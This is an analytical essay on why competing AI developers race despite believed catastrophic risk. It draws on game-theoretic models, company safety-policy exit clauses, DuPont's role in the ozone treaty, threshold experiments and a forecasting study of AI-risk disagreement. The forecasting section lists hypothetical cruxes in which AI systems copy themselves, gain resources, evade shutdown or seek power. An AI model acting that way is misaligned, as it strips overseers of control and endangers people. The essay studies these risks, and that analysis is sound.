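A safety floor can remove the premium if it raises the developer's estimate of its rival's safety. If the developer believes the floor has raised the rival's system from 0.7 to 0.8, it goes back to deploying at 25. If it believes the rival's system is at 0.9, and so safer than its own, it waits until 37.5, or longer if D is larger. But if the rival signs the agreement and lets nobody see its test results, the developer's estimate probably won't change.

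Joint evaluations could also make matters worse, because evidence that a particular rival is careless gives a worried developer a reason to hurry. If the evaluations showed that the rival's system was at 0.6, the developer would deploy at any positive value, even with D at 100. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous in general might instead bring a sceptic closer to the worried developer's view.

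Tan's own remedies are financial. One is to guarantee the second player a share of the prize. If the second player is certain to get a third of V, and both systems are at 0.8, players wait until the value reaches 75, which is the planner's choice. Competing companies may already have part of this guarantee, since the loser of a commercial race usually keeps some of the market. But a share of the prize does less for a developer that distrusts its rival. In an extension of Tan's formula to the developer that puts itself at 0.8 and the rival at 0.7, the same share raises the value at which it deploys from 12.5 to only about 33. If D is 200, the share has no effect, because the saviour premium already covers the whole cost of deploying.

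Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To match the planner's choice, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice one player's loss from a global catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.

He is also sceptical about "warning shots", smaller disasters that many people expect to make developers more cautious. In his model, a warning shot raises the players' estimate of D. This has no net effect if each player trusts the others' safety as much as its own, but it speeds up any player that trusts its own more. He thinks such an event would help only if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or prize-sharing. This conclusion is too strong, because a disaster could also change a developer's estimate of π, including the π of its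 own system. A developer whose own product caused the accident might well lose its saviour premium.

### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Tan assumes that if a developer waits, its rival will deploy. The cancellation depends on this assumption, which is easy to relax. Suppose the developer thinks its rival will deploy only with some probability, and that otherwise neither deploys and both get 0. The table shows the value at which the developer would deploy if it puts its own system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7.

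| Believed chance that the rival deploys | 0% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys at, if D = 100 | 50 | 31 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Deploys at, if D = 200 | 75 | 37.5 | 25 | 0 |

A developer that fears a larger loss waits longer if it puts the chance that its rival will deploy below two thirds, and goes sooner if it puts that chance above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. This threshold is the developer's estimate of its own risk (20%) divided by its estimate of the rival's (30%). A developer that thinks itself only slightly safer than its rival must therefore be nearly certain that the rival will deploy for its fear to become a reason to go first, while one that thinks itself ten times safer needs to see only a 10% chance.

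A worried developer's estimate of what its rival will do can matter as much as its estimate of the danger, and it can badly misjudge the rival. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion. He at first vowed to tell nobody, because he believed the discovery was a threat to mankind. When war broke out, his view of the danger hadn't changed, but he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

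*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, treats the rival's behaviour as a choice. Two countries each pick a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The first gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

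If a country accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. For example, if A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 30, the gain is 16. Each country gets 60 if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone gets 46, so restraint can last.

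If the rival is already accelerating, though, a country gets 30 by joining in and 14 by holding back. The difference is again 16, however large c is, so Tan's cancellation effect is present in the RAND model too. In both models, fear won't restrain anyone who faces a determined racer. But in the RAND model the rival may be holding back, and then a large enough c gives both sides a reason to keep holding back.

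Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, when players can still choose to cooperate, while he describes a race already under way. That seems a fair description of the two models, but it doesn't show which one fits AI companies today. Developers are racing, but they release one model after another and can change speed between releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also slow down during a race, and a leader will do so if the danger is great enough, even if its rival never will. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 without waiting for its competitors. I would therefore treat Tan's result as a warning only about the final stage of a race, when one more deployment could settle the outcome.

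Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This threat can keep both restrained if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and, until it does, the countries earn more when both hold back than when both race. The second condition is doubtful for companies, which usually earn more from better products. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to punish a country that accelerates.

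Tan reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring. Early in a race, reliable checks can calm the players by showing each that the other is far from being able to deploy. Later, the same checks may show a lagging player that its rival is almost ready, and provoke it to rush out an unsafe system first. Root is more hopeful about shared danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, he extends his games to include existential and systemic risks that accumulate, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

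### Disagreement about the price of safety

Developers may also disagree about how much it costs to make a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to the others raises a developer's chance of winning a fixed prize. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, which would harm every developer and cancel the prize.

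The odds that a developer's system is safe are proportional to a number A, which measures how much safety a unit of computing power provides. Jensen and colleagues call a developer *safety-conscious* if it believes that A is low, meaning that safety takes a lot of computing power. This is close to believing that the risk is high. If one unit of computing power gives odds of safety of A to 1, a developer that believes A is 10 sees a 9% chance of disaster, while one that believes A is 100 sees a 1% chance.

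Jensen and colleagues find that an outsider can make the race safer by helping the more cautious developer, perhaps with cheaper computing power, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs about A are very far apart. A company that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend almost nothing on it, so it is better to help its competitor. But when one developer is only somewhat more cautious than the other, helping the more cautious one can lower overall safety, and subsidizing the other may do more good.

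They explain why in a related case, where the developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Helping the cautious developer puts the other one behind, and the one behind reduces its safety efforts to catch up. The cautious developer may not be able to make up for this with its own safety spending. Helping the less cautious developer instead gives it a lead, which lets it be more careful, while the cautious one still won't sacrifice much safety to compete.

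A very large subsidy avoids the problem. Once one developer is so far ahead that nobody can compete with it, it can focus on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero as its computing power becomes almost free. That result assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance, which is unlikely for AI. All of these findings are patterns seen when solving the model numerically for many sets of values, and they haven't been proven to hold in general.

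Their formula has another consequence, which they don't discuss. Suppose that avoiding a disaster is worth ten units of computing power to a developer, that safety grows with the square root of what it spends on safety, and that its performance is fixed. If the developer believes A is 10, its best choice is to spend about 0.5 units on safety, and it expects a 12% risk of disaster. If it believes A is 1, it spends about 1.2 units and expects a 47% risk. But if it believes A is 0.1, it spends only 0.2 units and expects a 96% risk. A more pessimistic developer therefore spends more on safety until it thinks disaster is about as likely as not, and beyond that point it spends less.

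A developer that pessimistic would see little point in a floor that required minimum safety spending. It might still value a limit on speed, which would give researchers time to find cheaper methods.

### One optimist among several developers

In Polborn's model, careful players loosen their restrictions to match the least careful one. The resulting risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how much slightly looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. Suppose two players both think catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. By Polborn's formula, the safest stable outcome carries a risk of about 7% if restrictions 1% looser than the rival's give a player a 51% chance of winning, and about 42% if they give a 57% chance.

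Complete recklessness is also always stable. But Polborn finds that when racing itself costs money, players may stop matching one another, and those who care much less about winning may hold back while the keenest player goes ahead.

All of these players want to win. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group can go wrong even if its members care only about the common good. In their model, several people could each take some action that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with an independent error. If the action is in fact harmful and each person has probability p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

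1 − (1 − p)^N,

where N is the number of people. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, this is 41%. They call the problem the *unilateralist's curse*. The average judgement in the group may be excellent, but the most favourable one decides.

A worried developer's saviour premium depends on its estimate of its own safety. If five developers all make honest but imperfect estimates, the one that overestimates its own safety the most has the strongest reason to go first.

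The curse also affects participation. When an agreement needs everyone's signature, one party that wrongly judges it harmful can block it. If five parties each had an independent 10% chance of making that error, they would lose a good agreement 41% of the time. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A lone mistake is therefore less common, but the developers may all be wrong together.

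Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. First, the group can share its data and reasoning before anyone acts, although they warn that people often still disagree afterwards. Second, each member can consider what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. In one of their examples, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates that the action is better than neutral by at least one standard deviation of its estimation error. Third, members can keep their own opinions but act on the group's decision, for instance by majority vote. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, a majority would wrongly approve the action less than 1% of the time.

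They give a similar example from science. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The reply *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics but points out that the central result depends on people not being fully rational. A fully rational member would already allow for the chance that they are the group's outlier. Bostrom and colleagues largely anticipate this point, and doubt that real people can do the calculation. AI developers also have commercial reasons to trust a favourable estimate of their own safety, so they are even less likely to discount it enough.

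### Exit clauses in the companies' own rules

Companies have allowed for careless rivals in their safety policies. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks and prepares for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said in the post *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

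OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI briefly explained the clause as a way to respond to shifts at the frontier of AI development.

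Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the revised framework appeared. One worry is that if every developer had the same clause, a single careless company could allow all the others to loosen their safeguards. The fourth condition limits how far they could go, but they could all still end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, which is not much better than the outcome in Polborn's model.

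The third condition is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how risks combine. If the least careful developer alone determines the danger, as in Polborn's model, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards almost to the rival's level without adding any risk. If each developer can cause a catastrophe independently, any loosening adds risk. For example, if the rival's risk is 20% and OpenAI lets its own rise from 5% to 15%, the total rises from 24% to 32%. Under the clause, OpenAI itself assesses how much risk its changes would add.

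An exit clause also has some merit, because a rival gains less by dropping its safeguards if it expects others to respond. The threat of a response sustains restraint in the repeated RAND game and in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The promise to announce any adjustment helps, because a threat deters only those who know about it. But only a release triggers the clause, so a rival could still gain a large lead by using a dangerous system internally to speed up its own research.

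Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause. A developer that pledges to pause on its own is committing to be the player that waits in Tan's model, and the more it trusts its own safety over its rivals', the more harmful that pledge looks to it. Amodei's 25% is among the highest risk estimates from the head of any leading developer, so believing the risk was high evidently wasn't enough to preserve the pledge. Commercial pressure could explain the change equally well. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that races because it fears its rivals' carelessness from one that races for money, but only the first has a reason to slow down when it sees proof that its rivals are being careful.

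## The ozone treaty and experiments on uncertain thresholds

In the models, a sceptic who can compete at the frontier usually causes the shared safety floor to fail. Yet sceptics sometimes join agreements. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. The largest producer supported the treaty while insisting that current emissions posed no immediate danger.

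### What DuPont said it believed

That producer was the American chemical company DuPont, which had about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's. In 1974, before anyone had observed any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

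DuPont responded by promising, in newspaper advertisements and in Congress, to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they caused a health hazard, according to Smith's (1998) study of the company's ethics. *Du Pont*, a campaign paper hostile to the company, quotes its chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in a trade magazine in July 1975. Meanwhile, DuPont helped pay for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

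Customers turned away from aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, which cost DuPont a third of its CFC business, according to Smith. European governments refused to follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's (1997) history of DuPont's strategy. From then on, DuPont urged that any further limits be international.

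For some years, new scientific findings favoured DuPont. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. No model had predicted such a large or rapid loss, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard models again with new production figures. CFC use was growing again, and almost every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

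In a position statement that September, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, and it noted that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over twenty years. But all the models predicted significant depletion if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and nobody knew what rate of growth was safe. Since finding out might take decades, DuPont thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide in the meantime, and it supported a United Nations protocol to do so.

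So DuPont's estimate of the present danger had hardly changed, but it now gave much more weight to the danger of unlimited growth. Only the second estimate is the kind of believed risk that matters for a safety floor. Similarly, an AI executive who calls today's models harmless may have said nothing about the danger of five more years of racing.

Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that the protocol froze CFC production at 1986 levels and then required cuts of 20% and a further 30% by the end of the century. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years. DuPont supported the compromise but still said the science justified a limit and not an immediate reduction.

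DuPont's last change of position took three weeks. On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged the company to honour its old promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, but gave no date. The same article reported that, by DuPont's own analysis, the treaty it had supported six months earlier would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century.

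### Whether the evidence did the work

DuPont has always said that it followed the science, and the events of March 1988 support that account. The company's substitutes, its profits and the terms of the treaty did not change between Heckert's two letters, so the panel's report is by far the best explanation for the timing of DuPont's decision. It probably helped that DuPont's McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry and had seen how it reached its findings. He and Steed recommended the phase-out as soon as the report appeared, and management accepted within a week.

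The scientific evidence explains DuPont's change of position in 1986 less well. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company made its real decision that year and only sped it up in 1988. In 1986 nobody had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and DuPont had other reasons to want a treaty.

DuPont had a financial incentive to support a limit on CFCs. They were a cheap commodity whose real price had not risen for more than a decade, and they made up only about 2% of the company's sales. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large firms had the chemical engineering expertise to make them. But customers had no reason to buy substitutes while CFCs were available. A worldwide limit would create a market for them, so a producer in DuPont's position might favour one even if it thought CFCs were harmless.

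This explanation is plausible but easy to exaggerate. Smith, who thinks DuPont put its shareholders first throughout, finds that it spent relatively little on developing substitutes until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. That looks more like keeping an option open than carrying out a plan to take over a new market. The profits weren't secure either. Electronics manufacturers soon switched to water-based cleaning, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

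Another reason was the fear of American regulation. In 1986, Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group believed that strict domestic limits were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont knew from the aerosol ban how much it hurt to be restricted alone, so a treaty that also bound its European competitors was much better for the company than an American law that didn't. DuPont could therefore support the treaty even if it still preferred no limit, because it expected to be limited anyway.

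European producers, who were under less pressure at home, were slower to agree. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes, and at first they accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth. A worried AI developer could face the same suspicion if it proposed a safety floor that also suited its own products.

The threat of regulation also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the evidence in 1988, because a scientific report can change a company's conduct if regulators believe it, even if the company doesn't. DuPont's officials knew that the panel's findings would bring regulation forward, and Congress was already considering legislation that went beyond the treaty.

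Two further explanations concern states. The protocol banned trade in CFCs between its members and countries outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain how such a ban can change a country's decision to join. Suppose there are five countries, and each gains 2.5 by staying out but loses 1 for every member that restricts trade with it. (These illustrative numbers leave out the effect of the restrictions on members.) If two of the other four countries have joined, a country still gains 0.5 by staying out. If three have joined, it loses 0.5 by staying out, so it joins too, and the fifth country then has even more reason to follow.

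This calculation doesn't depend on the country's opinion about ozone, so even a complete sceptic would join if enough of its trading partners had. But trade measures can't start an agreement, because some countries have to join before the threat is large enough. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the protocol dealt with this by setting a minimum level of participation, and they cite evidence from the economist Ulrich Wagner that early adoption by some countries led others to adopt. In their own experiment, groups were more likely to try linking trade to a shared goal when any one player could trigger the link, but more likely to succeed when the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it.

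Payments brought the poorer countries into the treaty. They mainly disputed who was responsible, since the industrialised world consumed more than 80% of CFCs, and they could have undone the treaty by refusing to ratify it while their own consumption grew. In London in 1990, the richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help with the costs, and the parties adopted a complete phase-out by 2000. The fund settled a dispute about fairness, not about the size of the danger. But it would also have worked on a country that doubted the danger, because a country loses nothing by complying if its full costs are covered.

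Profitable substitutes, the threat of harsher rules, trade measures and payments could therefore all make a doubter comply without changing its mind. The first two mainly give a company a reason to participate. They don't remove the temptation to sell a little extra of the restricted product, which grows more valuable as it becomes scarce, so national law had to address that. Three of the four also work only if someone else is already worried, whether regulators, trading partners or donors. The ozone evidence seems to have mattered most because it persuaded these groups and then turned a 50% cut into a phase-out. The commercial incentives explain why the producers went along so readily.

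### When players don't know where the danger begins

The hole over Antarctica was alarming partly because it suggested that ozone loss might have a threshold nobody had foreseen. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people cooperate when they face such a threshold. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the participants.

In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played a game once in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had contributed it. If the group fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

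In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips (15 per player). In other versions, the players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, or that the loss lay somewhere between €10 and €20, with every value in the range equally likely. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. Barrett and Dannenberg later added three narrower ranges for the threshold in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Each row of the table describes ten groups.

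| Threshold, in chips | Loss per player | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 153.5 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117.4 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 112.9 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 |

Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, but they failed when the threshold was uncertain by more than a very small amount. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, every group had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, and all but six were certain to avoid it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group reached even 140, the lowest possible threshold.

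The reason is that a single chip can prevent the loss. If the threshold is 150 and the others have brought the total to 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15 for a net cost of €0.95 (the price of €1 less the €0.05 return). The chip is worth buying whether the loss is €10 or €20, so doubt about which it is doesn't change the decision. Barrett, who set out the theory behind the experiments in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

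If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, far less than the €0.95 the chip costs. For the ten players together, the same chip is worth €2, including the small returns, so the group would do best to contribute all 200. But each player would rather the others bought the expensive chips, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

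When the threshold lies in a range of R chips, a chip is worth 15/R to its buyer, so an expensive one is worth buying only if R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. A range of 10 is below this limit, while a range of 20, where cooperation broke down, is above it.

Uncertainty about the threshold also affected what players pledged and whether they kept their pledges. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average player pledged 15.8 chips and contributed 7.7, even though the groups' proposed totals were higher than with a known threshold. In a questionnaire, players said they had made large proposals to encourage others to give. Ambitious joint statements from AI companies could be a sign of the same problem.

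All the players in a group had the same information, so the experiments did not directly test the effect of different beliefs. The payoffs can be used to calculate when a sceptic would contribute, though neither paper reports this calculation. Suppose one player gives the loss only a probability p, while the other nine contribute their full share. If the threshold is known to be 150, contributing nothing saves the sceptic a net €5.25, so they still contribute if p is at least 35%. If the threshold is only known to lie between 145 and 155, they contribute their full share only if p is at least 63%. With a range of 140 to 160, even a player who is certain of the loss does better by contributing less than the full share.

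The compliance threshold rises as parties become less certain where the danger begins. If they agree on where it begins, they can still cooperate despite disagreeing a good deal about how likely or how bad it is. If they don't know where it begins, they may fail to cooperate even when they all agree that a catastrophe is coming.

Evidence can arrive after people have started making decisions, as it did in the ozone case. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

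The vaguer warning had no significant effect. The more precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game well above those of groups that received no warning. Seven of the ten groups given the precise warning contributed at least $120, the average threshold, compared with three of ten without a warning, although with so few groups that difference could be chance. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them safe, so the other eight still risked falling short of the threshold.

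*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that these earlier experiments were easier than real life in one respect, since the players always knew the odds within the range. Players cooperate even less when they don't know the odds either, though groups do better if some members signal early that they will contribute and share the burden fairly.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

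In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly how far their capability can rise before it becomes dangerous. Real developers don't know this, and if their uncertainty is close to the wider ranges in the experiments, pacing may be much more fragile than in the model.

A sceptical company could dispute computer models of ozone loss for years, but it was much harder to dispute instrument readings that showed less ozone overhead than in 1969. AI developers lack comparable evidence. They have tests of what a model can do, but a sceptic can accept every result and still deny that it brings catastrophe any closer. One response is to agree on a danger point by convention, as a conditional limit would (a restriction that binds only once an agreed measurement reaches an agreed value). Developers would then know where the line was. But catastrophe follows only from crossing the actual threshold,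 so the parties would have to penalise anyone who crossed the agreed one.

A handful of companies dominate AI development, as they did CFC production, which makes it easier to bring the important parties together and to notice if one of them cheats. But AI developers have much more to lose from restrictions. DuPont could give up CFCs with little effect on its financial results, and it hoped to sell something more profitable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses depend on more capable models. Their position would resemble DuPont's if they had a safer kind of AI that only they could build and that customers would buy only if governments restricted the present kind, but no developer has announced one. Cheating would also have gained a CFC producer only some extra sales of a cheap gas, whereas it might give an AI developer a lead that nobody could reverse.

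Trade measures and payments might transfer better to AI, because neither depends on the sceptic's products or opinions. A group of states could deny chips or market access to developers that don't accept a shared safety floor. This would work only if the states controlled enough of what those developers need. Even then, a developer that expected to win everything by racing might accept losing its markets for a year or two.

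The damage to the ozone layer was also slow. Fourteen years passed between the hypothesis and DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, and the company was still making them in 1995, at the US government's request, because some users had no replacement. DuPont, the largest producer, was convinced only after a few per cent of the ozone had disappeared, a loss the world could withstand. Before a sudden loss of control over an AI system, there might be no partial damage to measure, or it might appear too late to negotiate.

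## What happened when sceptical and concerned forecasters tried to persuade each other

AI developers have no equivalent of the ozone measurements that persuaded DuPont, so those who disagree about catastrophe have to rely on argument and partial evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested how much these can reduce disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it paid 22 people with very different estimates of the risk from AI to work out why they disagreed.

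In 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records of predicting world events), as Rose Hadshar recounts in a post written with the institute. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. Participants had an incentive to persuade one another, but the two groups' forecasts hardly changed. Some critics thought the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying, while others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations.

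### Eight weeks of discussion

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they chose the two groups. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

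Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That definition is much narrower than the event to which Amodei gave a 25% chance.

The sceptics began by reading well-known arguments for worrying about AI. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

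| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and their average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

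Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In a final survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what that side had written about itself.

### Questions that could change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what they believed about the larger dispute. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to an existential catastrophe if the event happened. A good crux has to be plausible as well as informative, because someone who thinks an event almost impossible can't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

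The table gives the groups' median answers to six of the questions. For comparison, the medians at the start of the project were 0.1% for the sceptical group and 25% for the concerned group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: sceptics | Chance of the event: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% |
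| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.0% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |

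(Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

The question in the first row did most to bring the groups together. The question is whether METR or a similar body will conclude that the best models have all three abilities "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for catastrophic risks.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of this leading crux with a typical pair of participants, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 points. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The second outcome is more likely by the pair's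 own estimates, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, from nearly 23. The crux therefore reduces disagreement mainly because finding nothing would reassure the concerned participants.

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried, but wouldn't change if the alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned group gave more weight to the alignment researchers' opinion than to the superforecasters'.

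DuPont's behaviour fits this pattern, since it accepted the findings of a panel that included one of its own scientists. A joint evaluation may persuade a sceptical developer more easily if that developer's staff help run it.

Several often-discussed developments would not have changed the view of the median member of either group. These included average US economic growth of 4% a year and a US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed.

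### Why the groups stayed apart

The groups agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about how soon this would give AI control over events. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected physical tasks to remain difficult for machines, and expected companies and governments to adopt powerful systems slowly or decide against using them.

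Much of the disagreement disappears over a long enough period. Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of disasters, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being. The median estimates for the next thousand years were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, but for the period before 2100 they were 7.6% and 35%. Agreement about the next thousand years is of little use to a developer deciding whether to slow down this year.

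Each group also regarded its own view as the default and expected the other to produce the evidence. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard, so many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive alongside much more intelligent machines.

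The two groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. As the last row of the table shows, a theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%. It wouldn't change the estimate of the median sceptic, who had never given the theoretical problem much weight.

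Some sceptics also expected testing, security and government restrictions to keep AI under control, so their believed risk, which assumes no shared safety floor, could be well above 0.12%. A developer that is unworried because it expects the industry to take precautions has a weak case for refusing to take them itself.

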